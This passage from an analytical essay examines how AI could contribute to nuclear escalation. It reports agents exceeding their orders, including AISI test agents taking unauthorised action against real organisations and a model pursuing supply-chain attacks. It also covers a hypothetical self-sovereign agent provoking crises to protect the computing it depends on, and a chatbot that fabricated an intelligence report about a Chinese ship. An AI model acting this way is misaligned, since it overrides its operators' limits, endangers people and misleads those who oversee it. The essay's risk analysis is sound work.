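*Capability* is the best supported of these. Zero Energy shows that a model can break into a fairly secure network unaided, and several of Panda's scenarios need no hacking. A language model can easily write as a plausible missile expert. It would be much harder to keep up the deception for years without a mistake while rival experts and their own AI tools check every claim, and nobody has demonstrated this.

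The evidence for *persistence* is thinner. Money is probably not the main obstacle. At the rate of its median Zero Energy run, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $11 an hour, or $96,000 a year running continuously. Weaker models are far cheaper. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can cut off an agent that depends on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an agent that nobody could switch off would have to use an open-weight model. In tests earlier in the year, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps. Panda says only that a self-sovereign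 system is probably getting closer.

His argument may depend less on persistence than he suggests. The false expert needs lasting independence to build a reputation, but breaking into a network during a crisis takes a day or two, and an ordinary agent could do that before its developer noticed.

The *motive* is the least convincing part if it means a wish for war. Panda thinks a reasonably well-designed agent should not seek war, and a system that depends on data centres and electricity would have strong reasons to avoid it. He suggests instead that if two rival states tried to regulate the computing an agent relies on, it might stir up a crisis between them as a distraction. This would require long-range planning about world politics, which none of the 2026 incidents displayed. OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed in those cases involved routine research tasks. An *error* is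 easier to believe, because an agent looking for an answer on the wrong military network could alarm the network's owner without any aim beyond finishing its task.

In the spring of 2026, American forces acted on intelligence that a language model had made up, according to a CNN report relayed by Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine. The intelligence described a Chinese ship secretly carrying nuclear weapons parts through Middle Eastern waters, and aircraft took off with armed troops to board it. Minutes before the operation began, officials who were still checking found that the model had invented the story from intercepted signals and material from the internet. A person involved told CNN that the incident could have caused a war with China.

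The case supports Panda because officers nearly acted on a false report, but it also counts against him because people checked the report and stopped. The report came from the Americans' own trusted software, and they would probably be more suspicious of a stranger's claim. How much people can check in a crisis depends on how much time they have, and in this case they finished with only minutes to spare.

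One of the four premises largely holds, and the others hold in part or only in weaker forms. Panda has described a possible route to war, but nothing yet suggests that it is likely. The scenario needs fewer assumptions if it involves an error rather than a scheming machine.

### An agent that exceeds its orders

In a simpler case, with no independent AI, a state sends an agent to copy files from an opponent's network and the agent exceeds its orders. It might disable a security program to avoid detection and take down a system that feeds a warning radar. The escalation would be accidental, but it would look deliberate to the victim.

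Here the state supplies the computing and the access, and the agent needs no motive of its own. The victim does not have to be gullible either, because it would be right about who did it and wrong only about the intention.

Tests show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from one set of simulations and are weak evidence of how often a military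 agent would misbehave. Armed forces may also supervise their agents more closely than companies supervise a test. No government has publicly admitted that one of its agents went beyond its orders, but a government would have good reasons not to disclose this.

Better attribution could make this case worse. Suppose that leaders in a crisis find an intruder in a satellite network. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that the opponent ordered the intruder's actions, a 10 per cent chance that the opponent's AI agent exceeded its orders, and a 30 per cent chance that someone else is responsible. Investigators then trace the intrusion to the opponent beyond doubt. This rules out the third possibility and raises the chance that the opponent ordered the actions to 86 per cent. If the agent did exceed its orders, tracing the intrusion has made the leaders more confident in a false conclusion.

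The government responsible for the agent could say that its software acted without permission, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. It may also not know what its agent did. OpenAI had full access to its own records and still needed a week to recognise its agents in the Hugging Face attack. A hotline would help only if the government at the other end had already found out what its agent had done. An honest denial could therefore be dangerous. If a government sincerely denies an intrusion and then admits it days later, its opponent will be less inclined to believe what it says next. Opponents already mistake some spying for preparation to attack, and the government would find it harder to correct that mistake.

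### Finding flaws before the attacker does

The same skills help defenders. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. It responded with Project Glasswing, which lets technology companies use the model to find and fix such flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Nuclear command may benefit early. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that bringing AI into nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon, but that work continued, including on using AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

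Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on whether their models miss the same flaws. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and the defenders' model has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, so that they repair 18 on average. An attacker whose model is equally good, but whose misses are unrelated to the defenders', still has about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw they left. If the attacker's model misses exactly the same flaws, it finds none of the remaining ones. Similarity between models, which makes duplicate warning channels less safe, would therefore help the defenders here.

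The owners of NC3 can also give a model the full designs and software of their systems and let it spend months searching a copy for flaws, which an outsider cannot do. But a repair protects nothing until engineers install it, and changes to a nuclear system need careful testing. Old equipment may not accept a repair at all.

AI may also speed up attribution by comparing far more network records than human investigators could read, though no public case shows this working between nuclear powers. It would help most against Panda's scenario, because it could show that a third party was responsible, and the work of Cable and colleagues suggests that agents leave traces even when their developer does not monitor them. AI would help much less if an agent exceeded its orders, because investigators would have to establish intent. To do that, they would need the agent's instructions, which its owner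 would be reluctant to hand over during a crisis.

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

CIA director John Ratcliffe told an audience in Washington on 30 June that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". This wording comes from the text published by the CIA, Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quotes nearly the same words from the speech as he gave it. Ratcliffe said the idea had come up in conversations with the president's security and economic advisers.

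Ratcliffe did not develop the comparison or mention nuclear command. He was explaining to technology suppliers why the CIA had to adopt AI quickly, and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. His remarks are therefore poor evidence of what American intelligence believes about AI and nuclear war.

The comparison is defensible as a statement about importance, since intelligence agencies from five countries had warned eight days earlier that AI models could be months away from doing devastating damage to companies and governments. But it is misleading about how the technology works. The attacks on governments in the following months closed websites and interrupted services, but British pensions were still paid. Cyber capabilities also depend on secrecy, which makes them poor deterrents. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly over eighty years, while open-weight models have recently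 followed the leading ones within months. Cyberattacks are also harder to trace than missiles, whose tracks show where they came from.

*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, objects to such comparisons because they encourage the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race. Ratcliffe's phrase carries this risk. Officials who think of an AI model as a nuclear weapon may judge an intrusion by the worst the model could do, when the agent in their network may only have been looking for a public document.

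## AI in early warning and intelligence

An American president judging a network intrusion or a missile alarm depends on intelligence analysts and warning officers. AI is now common in the analysts' work but, as far as public evidence shows, plays a much smaller part in the warning officers' systems. Even so, a mistaken intelligence report can change how the president interprets a later alarm.

### What is publicly known

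The United States has disclosed the most. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described its plan to use AI to speed up human decisions to a Senate subcommittee. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that, in their judgement, nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, gives a similar impression in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He describes nuclear specialists asking why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

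Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, went further, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes, unless Cotton meant only staff work around the command system. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks and sensors feed them, so it is not obvious which programs count as part of NC3.

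Other states have mostly published promises of human control. In a 2022 United Nations paper, Britain, France and the United States committed to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers early warning, which informs those decisions, though the paper does not mention AI. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover early warning. Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, but it predates modern AI and is not evidence that Russian warning officers use AI. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have disclosed almost nothing, so most claims about AI in their warning systems are inferences from their other military programmes.

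The evidence about intelligence work is much better. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes American software that identifies speakers and translates intercepted conversations in more than 90 languages, and a CIA chatbot that summarises public sources. It adds that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the agency had produced its first such document. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, within five months. Any of these systems could influence a president's view of whether an opponent was preparing to attack, although none is a nuclear system.

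### What an alarm means

How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

In calm times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days, they should expect one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore means only about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

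If a crisis raises the prior chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 100, there would be 1,000 attacks over 100,000 such days. The detector would catch 990 of them and raise 99 false alarms. An alarm from the same detector would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

A conventional strike can cause this change without affecting the detector. If an opponent bombs a radar or a bomber base for conventional reasons, and leaders take it as preparation for a nuclear attack, they will interpret the next false alarm as they would in the second case. Destroying the radar also removes a check on satellite alarms. If the radar would miss only 1 real attack in 100 and it detects nothing after a satellite alarm, the probability that the attack is real should fall from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent.

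A cyber intrusion into an early-warning system can raise or lower leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack. If they suspect that the intruder has corrupted the detector, they should expect more false alarms, so an alarm should worry them less. But they may also take the intrusion as a sign that an attack is coming.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of a false alarm on a day without attack | Chance of attack after the alarm |
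|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, detector possibly corrupted | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 33% |
| Crisis, and leaders read the intrusion as preparation for attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 85% |

Leaders do not calculate this way, and nobody knows the prior probability of a nuclear attack, but officers do reason roughly like this, and it helped them in at least one famous case.

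### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch, and the alarm was over within minutes. Data from a test exercise had got into the live warning computers. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate facility.

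On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors had detected no missiles. When the fault returned three days later, engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. The computers constantly sent test messages that looked like attack reports with zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with other digits. The engineers redesigned the messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports.

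The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

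In a *Foreign Affairs* article that Dnes.bg summarises in Bulgarian (*Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*), Erin Dumbacher argues that only Petrov's judgment averted a catastrophic counterattack. That is probably too strong, because other officers and then the political leaders would still have had to believe the warning while the radars kept showing nothing. But relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and the leaders would have been ready to believe a report from Petrov that the attack was real.

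In the two American cases, the sensors worked correctly, but the computers between them and the officers produced false alarms. Officers ended both alarms by checking directly with the sensor stations. AI would occupy the same position as those computers, so this check would work only if officers could still reach the stations and understand the raw data.

In 1983 the sensor was wrong, and Petrov doubted its report of five missiles because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. That expectation was not in the sensor's data, but a program could apply the same rule if someone had thought to include it. The rule is less safe today, however, because strategists now take small nuclear strikes seriously. An officer or a program that dismissed every report of a five-missile attack might dismiss a real one.

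### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

The best-documented recent error involving AI, the false report mentioned earlier about a Chinese ship, started in ordinary intelligence work. The report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN disclosed it on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

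An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. The report prompted the boarding operation, but officials checked the evidence shortly before it was due to begin and cancelled it.

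CNN's sources are all anonymous. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

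CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar points out that it is also unclear what checks the report had passed and whether the analyst knew about the chatbot's mistake. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection or misread a real item in the manifest. A reviewer can catch an invention by asking for the source, but may need expert knowledge to catch a misreading.

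The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's opinion. Human analysts made a very similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when American intelligence reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The affair caused lasting anger in China but no fighting, so a wrongly suspected ship does not have to lead to war. But the *Yinhe* was inspected in port after weeks of diplomacy. In 2026, by CNN's account, armed Americans were about to board without such a delay, and a crew that resisted could have turned the mistake into a clash between nuclear powers.

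The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such a report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, but a language model can copy the format without anyone having done so. Schuler also reports that AI use across the military and intelligence agencies is decentralised, with no single standard for verifying its output.

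One of CNN's sources said that this kind of error was not isolated in the intelligence community. That is plausible because, with enough use, errors can get through regularly even if checks catch almost all of them. GenAI.mil's users entered tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If they entered 30 million, and 1 answer in 1,000 contained a serious factual error, there would be 30,000 errors. If users and reviewers caught all but 1 in 10,000 of those, three would still get through. Both rates are invented, most prompts probably concern office work, and nobody has said whether the analyst used this platform.

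The public reaction in China was mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts calling for joint work on AI safety. They were commenting months later on an operation that had not happened, so their comments are poor evidence of how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding.

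### False confidence

Shanahan described this kind of failure about six months before it happened. He thinks the danger of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is well understood, and that doing so is fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they use, and argues that this can happen even if no AI is installed in NC3.

An error might start in a conventional weapon's sensor or a staff officer's chatbot, pass into a broader assessment and end up in the advice a president receives. The people deciding may not know that AI was involved. In the ship case, officials found out about the chatbot only when they examined the evidence just before the operation.

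The earlier example shows how much false confidence could matter. Suppose officials install an AI system and believe it has cut false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 day in 10,000. In a crisis, the opponent's forces behave in ways not covered by the training data, and the system's real false-alarm rate is still 1 day in 1,000. Suppose also that leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. After an alarm, they will be about 91 per cent sure that an attack is under way, when they should be only about 50 per cent sure.

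Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would probably have helped in the ship case, since the operation stopped once officials learned where the conclusion had come from. It would help less once nearly every assessment carried the same label, because readers would still have to work out which parts to distrust. Shanahan also relies more on reasoning than on cases. He calls the spread of AI into systems next to NC3 "all but certain" but does not estimate how often an error there would reach a nuclear decision, and nobody else seems to have an estimate either.

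In a 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear war even while working for people who want to avoid one (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*). In their view, it could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation, and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

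*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic and others, reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans on three psychological blind spots: judging by feeling instead of by consequences, growing numb to very large death tolls, and seeing an option differently beside an alternative than on its own. All three increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

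An AI adviser would produce this kind of material, such as casualty projections and side-by-side options, but so can a staff officer with a spreadsheet. The abstract of the experiments does not mention AI, and the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary citizens who had nothing at stake. They support the claim that leaders could be swayed by how information is presented, but not that AI makes this worse.

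Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Presidents know that human advisers flatter them and can allow for it, but they may be slower to suspect a program of doing the same.

### When people follow the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is older than modern AI. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed wrong advice from it that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

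Real crews have made the same kind of mistake. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to rely too much on AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. This agrees loosely with the ship case, for which Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays statements from several CNN sources that younger analysts were more likely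 to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. However, younger analysts do not necessarily have only a little knowledge of AI, and most of the study's participants were not soldiers or analysts.

There are few experiments in a nuclear setting. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain reports and AI-assisted inputs. The simulation was a prototype, and its results are the participants' reflections. Researchers can use them to decide what to test, such as how a group's discussion changes after it sees AI output, but not to measure how strong the effect is.

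*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, claims that AI decision support may systematically push leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions on the use of force. In the experiments on automation bias, people followed the machine whichever answer it gave, so a program that wrongly reported "no attack" would bias them towards restraint. These results do not support a general push towards aggression, which would have to come from the program's own advice or from leaders having less time to decide.

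Automation bias weakens the common assurance that a person will check the machine. Suppose a warning officer catches 9 in 10 false alarms when starting from raw data, but only 5 in 10 after first seeing an AI system's verdict. The share of false alarms the officer misses rises from 10% to 50%, so the AI system must produce less than a fifth as many false alarms as the old equipment for the combination to be safer. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that the chatbot in the ship case was under direct human supervision when it misled the military.

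Officers also sometimes trust a warning system too little. Those who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one, and people would judge Petrov's distrust of his equipment very differently if the missiles had been real. Training has to teach officers when to trust a system, which is difficult if its failures are rare and the situation that matters most, a real nuclear missile attack, has never happened.

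### Forgeries in a crisis

AI used outside a government's own systems can also mislead it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It spread widely online, and several Indian news outlets treated it as real. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said the country's armed forces spent about 15 per cent of their time countering false stories.

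Some of the confusion concerned nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and that radiation was leaking. The Indian air force denied the strike, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak. On 10 May, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting was planned. Indian officials therefore had to interpret contradictory statements from Pakistan while the public argued about a strike that had not happened.

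AI's contribution is hard to determine. Nobody has shown that AI was behind the Kirana Hills story, and the contradiction about the meeting came from the Pakistani government. There is no public sign that either government changed its nuclear posture because of a forgery. The clearest harm was the time officers spent on corrections.

The war with Iran produced a similar mixture of AI-generated and genuine footage. Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln* describes an AFP investigation into two videos said to show the American aircraft carrier on fire. One was AI-generated and matched a clip posted on Instagram in August 2025. The other was real US Navy footage of a different ship that burned in San Diego in 2020. The navy knew its carrier's condition and could publish photographs of it. A forgery is more dangerous when it concerns something its audience cannot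 check quickly, such as what an enemy leader has said in private.

In an article relayed by Dnes.bg, Dumbacher describes a scenario in which a forgery convinces a nuclear-armed leader that an opponent is about to strike first. She cites a fake 2022 video of Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms and a fake 2023 video of Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation. Neither is known to have fooled a government, and a fake speech cannot make a satellite detect a launch.

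A forgery could still affect how leaders read a satellite alarm. If it raised their estimate of an attack that day from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a false alarm from the detector in the earlier example would leave them 50 per cent sure of an attack instead of 1 per cent. A forgery and a false alarm would rarely coincide by chance. An attacker could time them together, but only with detailed, secret access to the warning network, and the need for such access already makes attacks on NC3 difficult.

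### Better sensing as a safeguard

AI could also reduce the number of false alarms. Shanahan accepts that it may stabilise relations between nuclear powers by improving early warning and tracking an opponent's forces more consistently. The argument depends on three assumptions: most false alarms contain signs that they are false, software can find those signs faster than people can, and leaders will use the extra time to think.

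The first assumption fits the three historical alarms well. In 1979 and 1980 the screens contradicted the sensors, and a program that constantly compared the two could have flagged the discrepancy within seconds, before fighters took off or bomber crews started their engines. In 1983 the Soviet system misread reflected sunlight. An image recognition program trained on years of cloud reflections might have classified it correctly, but the reflection might also have been unlike any in its training data, which is roughly the problem the Soviet software had.

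Faster assessment of a missile attack could give the president a small but useful amount of extra time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. If software shortened the assessment by two minutes and the president received those minutes, the time to decide would grow by at least a fifth. Armed forces could instead use the two minutes to launch sooner, which would leave the president with no extra time.

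Better detectors would make the remaining false alarms more convincing. If AI cut false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, leaders in the crisis example would be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real, instead of 91 per cent. But there would be only a tenth as many false alarms, which is a worthwhile trade-off as long as the improvement is real.

To be 95 per cent confident that a detector gives a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, its owners would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. Engineers can shorten the test by running the software on old sensor recordings, and the United States and Russia both have decades of them. These would include many clouds, rocket tests and equipment faults, but nothing from a war in which the radars were being bombed.

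## Machine speed and automatic retaliation

Even a reliable alarm is of little use if leaders have no time to consider it. The common claim that AI speeds up war can mean that an attack takes less time, that leaders have less time to respond, or that machines respond to each other with no human in between. Any of these can happen without the others.

AI can shorten the work before an attack, such as finding targets or breaking into a network, though it doesn't make a ballistic missile fly faster. The time leaders have to respond depends on how early they detect the attack and how long their staff take to assess it, so AI could give them more time even as attacks became quicker to prepare. Machines have responded to other machines for decades without a president's involvement. The Phalanx, a gun carried by American warships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without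 a human command. In their introduction to a set of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish automated self-defence from AI that informs the people who decide.

### Flash war

The best-known warning about automatic retaliation comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now directs research at CNAS. In an article for *Foreign Policy*, which CNAS (2018) also featured, he described the risk of a "flash war", in which both sides have automated their replies and a mistake by one system could set off a chain of attacks before anyone could stop it. In Rodriguez's summary of a later interview, armed forces don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but they fear losing to an opponent whose machines decide badly but faster. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that stock trading already happens too fast for people to intervene.

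The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment firm used a program to sell about $4 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows the American stock market. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster and prices fell further. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, put the market's loss at about $1 trillion within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then steadied and began to recover.

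The comparison with war holds in some respects. Trading firms keep their programs secret, as armed forces do, so nobody can test beforehand how rival programs will interact. Even if each program does exactly what its owner intended, together they can produce a result nobody wanted.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI should have a safeguard like the trading halts for individual stocks that regulators introduced after the 2010 flash crash. But a trading halt works because all orders go through an exchange, which can stop everyone at once, and two opposing armies have no equivalent. An army could install halts only in its own systems, and might fear an attack while they were paused. A missile strike also cannot be reversed the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash.

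In other ways war is less prone to such a collapse. Armies run out of missiles, and ships take hours or days to move. Some trading programs made the 2010 crash worse by shutting down, which left fewer buyers, whereas a weapon that stops firing usually reduces the fighting. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyber operations, or among drones and air defences that are already within range of each other. It could not lead directly to a nuclear launch unless a state had automated that decision too, but a conventional war might grow much larger before leaders learned of it.

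### Replies that grow or shrink

Whether fighting between two automated forces grows or dies down depends on how strongly each side replies. Faster exchanges bring either result sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange multiplies the intensity of the fighting by 1.1. After 30 exchanges, the fighting is about 17 times as intense. If each exchange multiplies it by 0.9 instead, it falls to about 4 per cent of its original level. Thirty exchanges take half a minute at one a second and a month at one a day.

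Speed also determines how far the fighting escalates before people can change the rule. If each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.1, and leaders need a day to notice the problem and order milder replies, then the intensity will rise by 10 per cent in that time with one exchange a day, but almost tenfold with one an hour.

Restraint by one side alone can reverse the trend. Suppose one side's replies are always 20 per cent stronger than the attack they answer, and the other side's are 20 per cent weaker. Each pair of replies then multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the fighting slowly fades. A gun that only shoots down missiles is restrained in this sense, but a system that also fires at the ship that launched them may not be.

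The example treats intensity as a single number, which real wars do not have. A small strike on a radar that serves nuclear forces could alarm an opponent more than a large strike on tanks.

### Machine speed in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the RAND research organisation by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect conventional conflicts. Players commanded these systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Players also changed the autonomy settings, which affected how fast their forces acted, to show resolve to their opponents.

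Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. They also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A machine that missed such an attempt would keep responding as strongly as before.

RAND describes the report as exploratory. A single wargame can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower systems.

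CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis simulations from early 2023 that varied the great powers' AI capabilities and left players uncertain about their rival's. The differences in capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. These findings are compatible with RAND's because CSIS studied how people plan when they are unsure about a rival's AI, while the escalation in RAND's game came from how fast the systems acted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the more hopeful possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about where they use it.

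### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warheads land. It appeals to states with missiles in fixed silos, which an attack could destroy. It also creates a deadline that forces leaders to decide before they can be certain the attack is real.

Faster and more accurate analysis could make this deadline easier to meet. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists this among the possible benefits of AI in nuclear systems. The later version of the article adds that the benefit would be smaller against an opponent with a small arsenal, which produces less data to process.

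Faster software can add only a limited amount of decision time, because it cannot make the missiles come into radar view any sooner. Even if analysis and consultation took no time, a president who waited for radar to confirm a 30-minute attack would have about 17 minutes to decide, compared with the current estimate of less than ten.

Short deadlines can also become part of a threat. The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could frighten an opponent by raising the risk of a war that neither side wanted. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". An article in War on the Rocks applies his ideas to AI and argues that faster events, less time for decisions and less human involvement increase the element of chance in a crisis. Some of that chance would exist even if no leader had chosen to make such a threat.

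### Perimeter

A state that is certain it can retaliate has less need to launch on warning. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to provide this certainty. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, operators first had to switch it on. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

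In this account, a person still made the final decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, by the former American official Christopher Ford, treats Perimeter as an exception to his view that leaders would refuse to give a computer control of nuclear launch. Perimeter is only a partial exception if the officer could refuse to launch. But an officer cut off in a bunker would have had few ways to check what the system reported.

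Much of the public account of Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and engineers who spoke after the Cold War. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. Outsiders do not know what sensors it uses now or whether any of its software is AI.

Moscow kept the system secret, although a deterrent works only if potential attackers know about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, suggested that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching at once. If he was right, the system's main purpose was to keep Soviet leaders from launching too hastily.

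### The case for automatic retaliation

In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own dead hand, based on AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave so little warning that an attack might destroy the American command system before the president could respond. An opponent who believed this might be tempted to attack. If retaliation were automatic, destroying the command system would gain the attacker nothing. None of these weapons needs AI, so the proposal would use AI to solve a problem that other technologies created.

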